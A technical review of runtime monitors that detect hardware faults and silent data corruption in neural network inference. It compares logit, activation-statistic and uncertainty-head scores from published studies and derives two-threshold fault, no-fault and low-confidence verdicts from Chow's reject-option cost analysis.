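# Fault, no-fault and low-confidence verdicts in the runtime monitoring of neural networks

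## Faults in neural network inference and the three verdicts of a monitor

A runtime monitor is a software or hardware component that checks each inference of a trained neural network, meaning each pass of an input through the network to an output. The monitors covered here look mainly for hardware faults, such as a particle strike on a memory cell or a miscalculation in an ageing circuit, that make the network return an output a healthy copy would not have returned. Most published monitors choose between two verdicts, fault and no-fault. A monitor with three verdicts can also return low-confidence when its evidence is not enough to decide between the two and the system needs a further check.

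The most important faults raise no error signal, and engineers call them silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices in its data centres, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips of the kind radiation causes.

### From an input to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are set during training, and adds up the products. It then applies an activation function to each sum. A common one, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Many image networks also contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small patch.

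The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a network has three classes and produces the logits 4 for car, 2 for truck and 1 for bicycle. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, giving about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum. The results are 84% for car, 11% for truck and 4% for bicycle, so the label is "car". Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the label depends only on which logit is largest. The percentages depend only on the differences between logits, so a fault that raised all three logits by the same amount would not change the output.

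### What one flipped bit can do

Many reliability studies use networks that store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for its digits. Flipping the lowest bit of 0.1 changes it by less than one part in ten million. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) explains that flipping bit 30, the top bit of the exponent, turns 1 into infinity and 0.1 into a number of the order of 10^37. The same flip turns 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. In the value 3, bit 30 is already set, so flipping it shrinks the number almost to zero.

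The damage from a bit flip depends on the value as well as on the bit. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped one chosen bit 65,536 times across the activations of a layer in a small image network. The flip had little or no visible effect on accuracy in some ranges of values but caused a steep drop in others.

The error can end in three ways. Often the network masks it. If the corrupted number drives a sum below zero, ReLU replaces the sum with zero, and if a neighbouring activation is larger, pooling discards the corrupted one. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, measured this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 16-bit numbers. On average, ReLU and pooling masked 84% of the faults before the last layer, and only a small fraction of the rest changed the ranking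 of classes. Masking is also the usual outcome in newer networks. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped single bits while six small language models ran on a graphics processor (GPU), and on average 21.7% of the runs ended abnormally.

Other errors break the computation visibly. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN can spread through the later layers and make the softmax output meaningless. A corrupted memory address can crash the program. A simple check catches either case without statistics.

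The remaining errors are silent data corruption. Chai and colleagues traced one run in which a single bit flip changed an intermediate value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37, yet the program finished normally and delivered a wrong output. Li and colleagues found cases in which a fault made a network label a truck as a bird, which could make a self-driving car brake too late.

A check for NaN and infinity would miss most silent data corruption. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. NaN and infinity together made up 1.01% of some 600 million silently corrupted values. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. These figures count single values in short programs, and a wrong value early in a real network might still grow into an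 infinity later. In networks that run on 8-bit integers, the check is no use because the integers cannot represent NaN or infinity. A test for unusually large values is also of little use in these networks, because healthy values already fill the whole available range (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*).

### Transient and persistent faults

A transient fault disappears when the computation runs again, while a persistent fault remains until someone repairs the hardware or reloads the stored data. The same physical cause can produce either kind. A particle that disrupts one multiplication corrupts one inference, but a particle that hits a stored weight leaves the weight wrong for every later inference until it is reloaded.

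*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a persistent fault in a board under a proton beam. The board classified pictures in blocks of 100, drawn from a pool of ten images. In one block the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the system log and power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers stopped only at the next scheduled reload, and the team could not identify which component had failed. The workload also stopped completely seven times in the same campaign. A watchdog that checks only whether a program is still running would have detected those seven stoppages but not the 39 wrong answers.

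Some defects are permanent but cause errors only intermittently. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters and replayed the workloads that had exposed them. A device might give a wrong result on every replay or on only one in a hundred million, so a clean second run does not prove that the device is sound. The study concerns training, but nothing in the mechanism rules out the same errors during inference.

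### Wrong answers from healthy hardware

A neural network can make mistakes even when its hardware works correctly. Fault studies therefore compare its output with that of a fault-free run on the same input, not with the true label. Li and colleagues use four definitions of silent data corruption. Under the one they call most critical, a corruption occurs when the top-ranked class differs from that of the fault-free run. Here, "critical fault" has this meaning. If a fault-free network always labels a certain truck as a bird, a hardware-fault monitor should return a no-fault verdict, even though the label is wrong.

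Studies differ in which faults they count, and this affects the numbers they report. Mahmoud and colleagues count only faults that overturn an originally correct label, so they exclude a fault that turns a wrong label into a right one. Chai and colleagues count a change in any token (a word or word fragment) of a language model's output.

During operation, a monitor has neither the fault-free output nor the true label. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that true labels are unavailable to vision systems in general, and conclude that errors in these systems have to be detected indirectly. A monitor typically computes a score from what it can observe and compares that score with a threshold.

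### The three verdicts

The system uses the output after a no-fault verdict. After a fault verdict, it discards the output and starts a recovery, for example by reloading the weights or switching to a backup. After a low-confidence verdict, it withholds the output or uses it provisionally while a further check runs, such as a second run of the same inference. The result of that check should change the verdict to fault or no-fault.

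The invented scores below show why a third verdict can help. A higher score means stronger signs of corruption, and the monitor flags every inference that scores at or above its threshold.

| Inference | Computation | Score | One threshold, 0.30 | One threshold, 0.70 | Two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fault-free | 0.05 | no-fault | no-fault | no-fault |
| B | fault-free | 0.20 | no-fault | no-fault | no-fault |
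| C | faulty | 0.40 | fault | no-fault (missed) | low-confidence |
| D | fault-free | 0.45 | fault (false alarm) | no-fault | low-confidence |
| E | faulty | 0.55 | fault | no-fault (missed) | low-confidence |
| F | fault-free | 0.60 | fault (false alarm) | no-fault | low-confidence |
| G | faulty | 0.80 | fault | fault | fault |
| H | faulty | 0.95 | fault | fault | fault |

No single threshold classifies all eight inferences correctly. The threshold must be 0.40 or lower to catch C, but then D and F cause false alarms. Avoiding a false alarm on F requires a threshold above 0.60, which misses C and E. A threshold of 0.50 gives one false alarm and one missed fault. With two thresholds, the scores between them form a confidence band, and the monitor gives a fault or no-fault verdict only for scores outside it. Four of the eight inferences then need a further check, and whether this is worthwhile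 depends on the resources the check requires and how reliable it is.

Three-valued verdicts have a precedent in runtime verification, which checks a running program against a formal specification. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor that returns "true", "false" or, when the observations so far do not decide the question, "?". That "?" follows from logic, whereas the low-confidence verdict in the table above results from overlapping scores. For neural networks, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a monitor that returns "accept", "reject" or "uncertainty", but it compares a network's behaviour with past correct and incorrect decisions and does not look for hardware faults.

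Hardware-fault monitors seldom have an explicit third verdict for low confidence. Mahmoud and colleagues rerun an inference whenever the two highest class probabilities are too close together. The small gap can be read as a low-confidence verdict and the rerun as the check that resolves it, although they do not describe it that way. Ahmed and Tahoori (2024), in *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, set a lower and an upper bound on a score, but their monitor gives only two verdicts, "fault-free" between the bounds and "faulty" outside them. They suggest that an alarm could trigger more rigorous tests, which would bring their scheme closer to a three-way one.

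### Error rates and fault injection

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of faulty inferences that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of fault-free inferences that it flags. In the table, a single threshold of 0.30 gives a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 lowers these rates to 50% and 0%, respectively.

An operator can't tell from a monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates alone how many of its alarms are real. If ten inferences in a million are faulty, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will raise nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Both rates also depend on whether a study counts masked faults, which don't change the predicted label. Counting them can lower the score of a monitor that misses them, while excluding them makes any alarm they trigger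 a false one.

Real faults are too rare for researchers to measure these rates from them, so they use fault injection, corrupting values on purpose and recording what the network and the monitor do. The method that takes the least computing flips bits in weights or activations in software. Other tools corrupt the instructions of a running GPU or simulate the chip in detail, which is more faithful but far slower. Tung and colleagues' gate-level study took over three million simulator hours.

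Most injection studies of neural networks flip one bit at a time, but there is reason to doubt that defective chips behave this way. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the corrupted values that were neither zero nor a special code. Because the simulated defects were permanent, the result does not discredit the one-bit model for particle strikes. Results also depend on which bits are flipped. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) leaves bit 30 out of its injections to avoid persistent NaN and infinity values, but this also excludes the flips that turn 0.1 into an enormous but valid number. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which fault model was used.

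### Two senses of "uncertain"

An inference can be doubtful because of its input or because of the computation. If the picture is blurred or shows something the training data did not cover, even a fault-free network has poor grounds for any label. A fault may also have altered the values the network computed from a clear picture. Ahmed and Tahoori describe faults as another layer of uncertainty on top of the uncertainty from the model and the data.

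A monitor that reads only the output can confuse a fault with an ambiguous input. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a network that, without faults, scores a picture of a car as 83% car and 11% truck. One fault lowers car to 58% and raises truck to 36%, but the label stays correct. Another fault swaps the original scores, so the network labels the car a truck with 83% confidence. A monitor that flags narrow margins would flag the first result, which is harmless, and accept the second, which is wrong. A fault-free network could also produce 58% and 36% for a car half hidden behind a wall, so the monitor couldn't tell from those two scores whether a fault had occurred.

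Softmax probabilities are an unreliable measure even of uncertainty about the input. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

To avoid confusing unfamiliar inputs with hardware faults, Ahmed and Tahoori assume that inputs in use resemble the training data, so an unusual score points to the hardware. If that assumption fails, an unfamiliar picture could set off a hardware alarm on a sound device. Rerunning the picture on healthy hardware would return the same scores. This would rule out a hardware fault, but the label would still be doubtful.

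## The scores from which a monitor judges an inference

A monitor can take its evidence from the logits, from the activations of the hidden layers, or from an extra output that engineers add to the network. Reading logits takes almost no extra computation, because every classifier already produces them. Hidden activations can show a fault more directly, but the monitor needs access to the inside of the network to read them. Every score described here gives some faulty inferences the same values as fault-free ones, so a monitor might need a low-confidence verdict for inferences with those values.

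### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest score is the largest logit:

maximum logit = max_c z_c

The use of the largest logit as a score comes from open-set recognition, the task of detecting pictures that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. A network trained on aeroplanes but not helicopters must still give a helicopter one of its labels, and the largest logit is then usually smaller than for a familiar object. Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Open-Set Recognition* that a critical fault would disturb the logits in a similar way, so a monitor could flag inferences whose largest logit is low.

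The energy score uses all the logits:

energy = T · log Σ_c e^(z_c/T)

The temperature T controls how far the largest logit dominates the sum, and Gavarini and colleagues set it to 1. (They print the formula with a minus sign in front, but their monitor flags low values, which fits the version without it.)

For the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the car example, the maximum logit is 4 and the energy is log 64.7, or 4.17. The difference, 0.17, is the negative logarithm of the highest softmax probability, 84%. This relation always holds when T = 1, and the difference is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes. The two scores therefore tend to rise and fall together.

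Both scores keep information that softmax discards. A fault that raised all three logits by ten would raise both scores by ten but leave the softmax output unchanged. A more dangerous fault would swap the logits of car and truck, changing the label but neither score, so no threshold on either score could detect it.

Gavarini and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 268,346 weights. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and another on SVHN, digits cut from real-world photographs. They injected stuck-at faults, which hold one bit of a stored weight permanently at 0 or 1. With 32 bits per weight, about 17.2 million such faults are possible, and the team drew a random sample of 16,609. They set aside outputs that contained NaN or infinity, since those faults are not silent, and sorted the rest by whether the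 label had changed.

The team set the threshold from a chosen false-positive rate, such as 10%. They scored every faulty output whose label had not changed, and the threshold was the value at or below which 10% of these scores lay. With 1,000 such outputs, it would be the hundredth-lowest score. The monitor flags any inference that scores at or below the threshold.

In this study, a "false positive" is therefore a flagged harmless fault rather than a flagged fault-free inference. The difference is smaller than it looks because each bit already holds 0 or 1, so one of its two stuck-at faults changes nothing. About half of the sampled faults should therefore have produced exactly the fault-free output.

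The study compared four scores. OpenMax revises the logits according to their distance from the average logits of the predicted class. ODIN alters the picture slightly, in a direction computed from the network's gradients, and runs the inference again. This more than triples the computation per inference, so the team used ODIN only as a benchmark. The table shows the share of critical faults that each score caught.

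| Dataset | False-positive rate | Maximum logit | Energy | OpenMax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 34% | 33% | 2% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 73% | 70% | 39% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86% | 84% | 90% | 96% |
| SVHN | 1% | 19% | 16% | 13% | 28% |
| SVHN | 10% | 70% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| SVHN | 20% | 87% | 83% | 88% | 95% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the maximum logit missed two thirds of the critical faults on CIFAR-10 and four fifths on SVHN. To catch them all, the monitor would have had to flag 69% of the harmless faults on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN. The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of how much the scores of the two groups overlap, is the chance that a randomly chosen critical fault looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The maximum logit had an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on SVHN,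 and energy had 0.93 and 0.90.

The rule also flags an inference only when its score is low. If a fault greatly raises the logit of a wrong class, the inference gets a high score and the monitor accepts it.

The best of these scores seems to depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares them on unfamiliar pictures, not on hardware faults. The highest softmax probability had the lowest error rate on ResNet-50d, the energy score on MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit on Swin Transformer. An engineer would probably have to repeat the comparison for each network, with injected faults.

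### Top2Diff

Top2Diff is the difference between the scores of the two highest-ranked classes. Mahmoud and colleagues introduced it for softmax probabilities, where it is 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73 in the car example. *DOC* (Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues, 2025) computes it on the logits, where it is 4 − 2 = 2 in the same example.

A monitor needs different thresholds for logit differences and probability differences. In a network with only two classes, a logit difference of d becomes a probability difference of tanh(d/2), so logit differences of 5 and 10 become 0.987 and 0.9999. Softmax compresses the scores of all confident answers into a narrow range just below 1, even when their logit differences are far apart.

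The reasoning behind the score is that a fault needs to do less damage to change the label when the two highest class probabilities are close. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by injecting single bit flips while AlexNet classified 1,000 pictures. The rank correlation between a picture's fault-free Top2Diff and the number of flips that changed its label was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Using only the highest probability instead of Top2Diff gave −0.87. For correctly classified pictures with a Top2Diff below 0.01, up to 18% of the injected faults changed ResNet-50's label, compared with an average of less than 1% over all pictures and networks.

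These scores measure how vulnerable an inference is, not whether a fault has occurred. A low score is therefore a reasonable basis for a low-confidence verdict but a poor one for a fault verdict.

Turco and colleagues measured the score after the fault, which is closer to what a monitor would read in use. They injected 4,160 stuck-at faults into the weights of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A first check on the sums of each layer's activations removed most of the critical cases. Among the remaining faulty inferences, the label tended to change only where the logit difference was small. Their threshold marked 5.5% of the validation pictures as sensitive, and in the injection tests 90% of these had their label changed by at least one fault. But the threshold captured only about 67% of all the pictures that a fault could flip, so the overlap remains substantial even after the first check removes the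 obvious faults.

### A second network that reads all the logits

A single number computed from the logits loses the information about which class each logit belongs to. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) keep this information in *ESupNNet* by passing the full list of logits to a small second network trained to recognise combinations that a fault-free network would not produce.

In one example, a digit classifier labelled a handwritten 5 as a 7 after one bit flip. For genuine 7s, the logit for 6 is normally the lowest of the ten. In the faulty inference it was among the highest, and the other logits also resembled those of a 5 more than those of a 7, which the maximum logit alone would not show.

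The supervising network for ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 250 and 100 neurons, and one output between 0 and 1. The monitor flags an inference when the output exceeds 0.5. To produce training data, the team flipped single bits in the main network's weights and biases and recorded the logits. Half of the training examples were wrong answers caused by a fault, a quarter were correct answers despite a fault, and a quarter came from the fault-free network. The team rescaled the logits before training so that the supervising network would not rely only on abnormally large values.

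Across five image classifiers, the AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. For ResNet-50, the monitor flagged 92.3% of the critical faults at a false-positive rate of 3.8%. The supervising network increased the number of parameters by 0.3% to 1.1%, and the main network needed no changes.

Two choices in the study affect how widely these results apply. The team flipped bits in a 16-bit format that covers only values from about −32 to 32, so no flip could produce the enormous numbers that are possible in 32-bit floating point. They also used only pictures that the healthy network classifies correctly, so the reported false-positive rate excludes the roughly 19% of ImageNet test pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong. The logits for those pictures may well look abnormal too, in which case the monitor would flag a fault-free device for an ordinary mistake.

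Cano-Páez and colleagues use two verdicts. But the supervising network outputs a continuous number, so an engineer could replace the single threshold with two and treat values between them as low-confidence.

### Quantile markers on hidden activations

A fault deep inside a network can show more clearly in the activations of the layers it passes through than in the final logits. These activations are difficult to monitor because one layer may produce hundreds of thousands of them. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) reduce each layer's activations to a few numbers that they call quantile markers.

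Two kinds of change in activations can precede a wrong answer from a network. In a peak shift, a few activations become far larger, which is typical of a bit flip in memory. This first moves the largest values in a layer and leaves the rest almost unchanged. In a bulk shift, many activations change slightly, including the middle and lower values, which is typical of a noisy or blurred picture.

The computation has three steps. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of an image network, produces a set of grids called feature maps, and the monitor adds up the activations in each one:

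F_c = Σ_(h,w) T_(c,h,w)

Here T is the layer's output, c is the number of the feature map, and h and w are the row and column. The monitor then sorts the sums F_c and computes eleven quantile markers q_p, with p = 0, 10, 20, …, 100. These are the minimum, the maximum and the nine values that divide the sums into tenths.

The last step compares each marker with its normal range. Before deployment, the team ran a fifth of the training data through the fault-free network and stored the lowest and highest value of every marker, q_min and q_max. During use, the monitor converts each marker into an anomaly value between 0 and 1. For a marker at or above q_min this is

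a = ½ · [1 + tanh((q − q_max) / |q_max|)]

and for a marker below q_min the numerator becomes q_min − q and the denominator |q_min|. (A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose a marker normally lies between 20 and 100. A reading of 50 gives an anomaly value of 0.27, a reading of 100 gives 0.5, and a reading of 300 gives 0.98.

A decision tree turns the anomaly values into a verdict through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether the top marker of a certain layer exceeds 0.6. Each answer leads to another comparison or to a verdict. Training uses labelled examples to choose the comparisons. An engineer can read the finished tree and see which marker caused an alarm, which is harder with a second neural network.

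Geissler and colleagues tested the method on three object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture, and on the classifiers ResNet-50 and AlexNet. They flipped single bits in weights and activations stored as 32-bit numbers, and corrupted pictures with noise, blur or reduced contrast. With all markers in use, precision (the share of alarms that were real) was 96% to 98%, and recall (the true-positive rate) was 98% to 99%.

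Most of the markers were redundant. The object detector Yolo has 75 convolutional layers and so 825 markers, but two markers from two layers were enough to keep at least 95% of the original precision and recall. Across all the networks, two to four markers were enough. With this reduction, Yolo's precision on one dataset fell from 97.4% to 92.0%, although some other networks lost less than one percentage point. One of the markers usually had to be in the last few layers, because a fault there would otherwise go undetected. The other worked best in the first half of the network, where it helped to distinguish a corrupted picture from a memory fault.

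The monitor can make that distinction because the tree returns a type of fault as well as an alarm. When the team counted an alarm as correct only if the tree also named the right category (memory or input), precision was still between 96% and 98%, and recall between 95% and 100%. This partly separates the two senses of "uncertain". But the results cover only the three kinds of corruption in the training examples, and an object from an unknown class might produce a different pattern.

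The precision figures also need care because the data had about two faulty cases for every fault-free one. Faults are rare in use, so a much smaller share of alarms would be real. Geissler and colleagues also report true-negative rates of 99.6% to 99.8% for the individual fault types, so two to four in every thousand cases outside a type were wrongly assigned to it.

The choice of faults probably also helped. Random bit flips changed the result in only 1% to 3% of runs, so the team added many runs with flips in the three highest exponent bits. Those flips cause the largest peak shifts. The study did not test networks of 8-bit integers, in which a peak can't rise above the normal range in the same way.

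### Successors that read layer statistics

Later monitors also summarise each layer, but with a wider range of statistics. *EPSILON* (2025) is a method for networks that run on approximate hardware, which saves energy by tolerating small errors in arithmetic. Before deployment, it derives a statistical signature for every layer from a fault-free network. The signature includes quartiles, the values that divide the activations into quarters. *EPSILON* also gives more weight to the layers in which faults do the most harm. Quartiles reduce the influence of outliers, which is useful when small errors are normal. But a single huge activation is also an outlier, so quartiles alone would be a weak test for a peak shift.

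*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) moves the measurement into the chip. It is designed to detect an attacker flipping chosen bits in the stored weights, but corrupted weights affect the activations in the same way whatever the cause. Counters beside the arithmetic units record statistics of each layer's activations, including the mean, the variance, the share near zero and the heaviness of the tail. A trained classifier compares these statistics with a stored fault-free profile.

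After an alarm, a second score indicates which layer is affected. It is the average relative change of the layer's k statistics:

ASI = (1/k) · Σ_j |(v_j − v_j,clean) / (v_j,clean + δ)|

Here v_j is the current value of a statistic, v_j,clean is its stored value and δ is a small constant. The monitor flags a layer as suspect when the layer's change exceeds the average change across layers by more than two standard deviations.

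An ensemble of three larger classifiers reached a detection accuracy of 98% on image networks and 74% to 95% on language models. Rahaman and colleagues report the hardware overhead for a compact network that imitates this ensemble, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons. The overhead is less than 4% in chip area, less than 3% in energy and about 10% in time per inference. The design sends only a two-way verdict and, optionally, the number of the suspect layer outside the protected part of the chip. A low-confidence verdict would also require the underlying score.

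### The uncertainty fingerprint

Ahmed and Tahoori build the score into the network by adding a second output layer, the uncertainty head, next to the one that produces the label. Both layers receive the same activations from the layers before them, so one pass of the input yields both the label and the score. The score, called the uncertainty fingerprint F, is the largest value that the uncertainty head produces.

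Training takes place in two stages. The main network first learns its task from 80% of the training data. Its weights then stay fixed while the uncertainty head learns from the remaining 20%, with the loss function

L = α · (1/N) · Σ_n (1 − F(x_n))²

where N is the number of inputs in a batch, x_n is one of them and α sets the strength of the loss. The loss is smallest when the fingerprint equals 1 for every input, so on a sound device the values gather around 1. A fault that alters the shared activations should push the fingerprint up or down. The training needs no injected faults, because the head learns only what normal operation looks like.

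Ahmed and Tahoori set the lower and upper limits for this score at the 2.5% and 95% quantiles of its values on fault-free validation data. (They print the upper one as 9.5% in one place, which must be a typo.) Scores between the limits are considered normal and get a no-fault verdict, so the interval is not a confidence band.

These quantiles should leave 7.5% of fault-free inferences outside the limits. The measured false-positive rates were 7.25% on Flowers-102, 9.72% on CIFAR-10, 11.17% on SVHN and 12.5% on a set of breast cancer scans. The last three rates may exceed 7.5% partly because the method removes extreme scores before it computes the limits, which brings the limits closer together.

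Widening the interval to the 1.5% and 97% quantiles lowered the four rates to 5.75%, 6.8%, 8.65% and 6.25%, and the true-positive rate fell by about 2%. A three-way monitor could use both pairs of limits, giving a fault verdict when a score falls outside the wider pair and a low-confidence verdict when it falls between the two pairs. On CIFAR-10, about 3% of fault-free inferences would then get a low-confidence verdict, but 6.8% would still get a fault verdict.

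The networks in these tests were mostly binary, with every weight and activation either +1 or −1. No value in such a network can become very large, so a monitor has no peaks to find. Ahmed and Tahoori corrupted a percentage of all weights or activations at random and counted the share of inferences that the monitor flagged. Once the faults had lowered accuracy by more than 20%, the median share was usually close to 100%. The weakest result was about 85%, on CIFAR-10 with 15% permanent faults.

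Coverage was much lower when the damage was mild. With permanent faults at a rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by an average of 2% and the monitor flagged only about 20% of inferences. It flagged 9.72% on a fault-free device, so an alarm was only about twice as likely on the damaged one. Ahmed and Tahoori consider such faults benign because the network still works almost as well as before. That is reasonable for deciding when a device needs repair, but less so if a single wrong label can cause harm. Even a 5% rate means one value in twenty is wrong, far more damage than one particle strike would cause.

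### Cost, access and overlap

The table compares what each score requires. "Preparation" means the work before deployment.

| Score | Access needed | Preparation | Reported extra cost | Where faulty and fault-free values overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit or energy | logits | threshold from injected faults | negligible | swapped logits, or a wrong class with a high logit |
| Top2Diff | probabilities or logits | threshold from injected faults | negligible, before any follow-up check | confident wrong labels and ambiguous pictures |
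| Supervising network | all logits | training on injected faults | 0.3–1.1% more parameters | critical faults with normal-looking logits |
| Quantile markers | two or three hidden layers | training on injected faults and corrupted pictures | 0.3–1.6% more time for object detectors, 10.7% for ResNet-50, 53.8% for AlexNet | changes too small to move the chosen markers |
| Layer statistics in hardware | counters inside the chip | training on injected bit flips | about 10% more time | weaker separation in language models |
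| Uncertainty fingerprint | the activations before the last layer | training of an extra head on fault-free data | 0.2–5.5% more parameters, under 0.05% more arithmetic | low fault rates |

A company that buys a finished network and can see only its outputs can use only the scores in the first three rows, or only Top2Diff if the network returns probabilities without logits. Quantile markers don't change the network's weights, but they require access to its hidden layers. Extracting them takes up a larger share of the computation in small networks. The fingerprint adds very little arithmetic, but a fifth of the main network's training data is set aside for the uncertainty head. Ahmed and Tahoori estimate that training the main network on all the data would have raised accuracy by 0.1% to 1%.

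The detection rates can't be ranked in the same way, because the studies injected different faults. Ahmed and Tahoori claim a large advantage over the maximum logit, citing the false-positive rates of 45% to 98% that Gavarini and colleagues needed to catch every critical fault. But Gavarini and colleagues injected one stuck bit at a time into 32-bit networks, while the fingerprint's near-complete coverage came from binary networks in which several per cent of the values were wrong. Ahmed and Tahoori also plot both scores for the same soft faults, random bit flips in the weights, which is a closer comparison. The maximum logit still overlapped with its fault-free values at most fault rates, while the fingerprint moved further from its own as the rate rose. The plot does not show how the fingerprint would respond to a single flipped bit.

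## Where to put the two thresholds

If the low-confidence band between the two thresholds is too wide, the system checks too many sound inferences. If it is too narrow, the monitor returns a fault or no-fault verdict in cases it should have left open. The best thresholds depend on how serious each kind of mistake is, how many resources a check takes and how often faults occur.

### Chow's reject option

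The theory began with machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, published it in 1957 and extended it in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers. A damaged 3 may look much like an 8, and the machine can either choose one of them or reject the character and leave it for a second scan or a human reader. Engineers call this ability to withhold a decision, for a stated penalty, the reject option.

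In the 1957 paper, Chow assigns a loss to every combination of true character and decision. The loss is smallest for a correct reading, larger for a rejection and largest for a misreading. It can also vary between misreadings, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. The machine estimates the probability of each character from the signal and chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss.

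The 1970 paper treats a simpler case in which every error costs W_e, every rejection W_r and every correct reading W_c. The machine then rejects a character when its highest probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

If the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, then t is 0.1 and the machine rejects any character whose most likely class has a probability below 90%. With only two classes, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a machine with t above 0.5 never rejects.

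A fault monitor also has two classes, faulty and fault-free. The 1970 rule treats both kinds of error alike, so it would centre the monitor's band on 50%, but a missed fault usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The 1957 paper avoids this by weighting the two errors separately. *MOBA* (2019) describes the resulting rule for two-class problems, which has one threshold for each decision. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors a similar rule: withhold treatment when a disease is improbable, treat without further tests when it is very probable, and test only in between.

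### Deriving the two thresholds

Let p be the probability that an inference is faulty, given its score. A missed fault has loss M, a false alarm has loss F, and a further check that always determines whether the inference is faulty has loss R. Each loss is measured relative to the correct verdict, so recovering from a real fault counts as zero loss.

| Verdict | Cost if faulty | Cost if fault-free | Expected cost |
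|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault | M | 0 | pM |
| Fault | 0 | F | (1 − p)F |
| Low-confidence | R | R | R |

A check is cheaper than accepting the output when R < pM, which means p > R/M. It is cheaper than raising an alarm when R < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − R/F. The low-confidence verdict is therefore the cheapest when

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

Such a band exists only if R/M is smaller than 1 − R/F, which rearranges to

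R < MF / (M + F)

Without a check, the monitor should switch from no-fault to fault at p = F/(M + F), where both verdicts have an expected loss of MF/(M + F). This is the highest expected loss for a two-way monitor with that threshold, so a check whose loss exceeds this limit is never worth running.

Suppose the loss is M = 1000 for a missed fault, F = 10 for a false alarm and R = 1 for a check. The monitor should then give a low-confidence verdict, and so trigger a check, when the probability of a fault, p, is between 0.001 and 0.9. At p = 0.05, the expected loss is 50 for accepting the output, 9.5 for raising an alarm and 1 for checking. A monitor with only fault and no-fault verdicts would switch between them at p = 0.0099. Checks are worthwhile for some values of p as long as R is below 9.9.

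The lower threshold doesn't depend on F, and the upper one doesn't depend on M. If F, the penalty for a false alarm, were 2 instead of 10, the upper threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and the lower one would stay at 0.001. An engineer who is unsure how much harm a missed fault would do can still set the upper threshold. R includes delay as well as computing time, and it varies greatly between kinds of check.

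### When the check can miss faults

Real checks are imperfect. Suppose a check overlooks a share m of the faults it examines but never raises a false alarm. The expected cost of a low-confidence verdict is then R + pmM, and the same two comparisons give

R / ((1 − m)M) < p < (F − R) / (F + mM)

A band exists only if R < (1 − m) · MF/(M + F). The table shows the effect on the example.

| Share of faults the check misses | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
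|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0010 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.0010 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.082 |
| 50% | 0.0020 | 0.018 |
| 90% | no band | no band |

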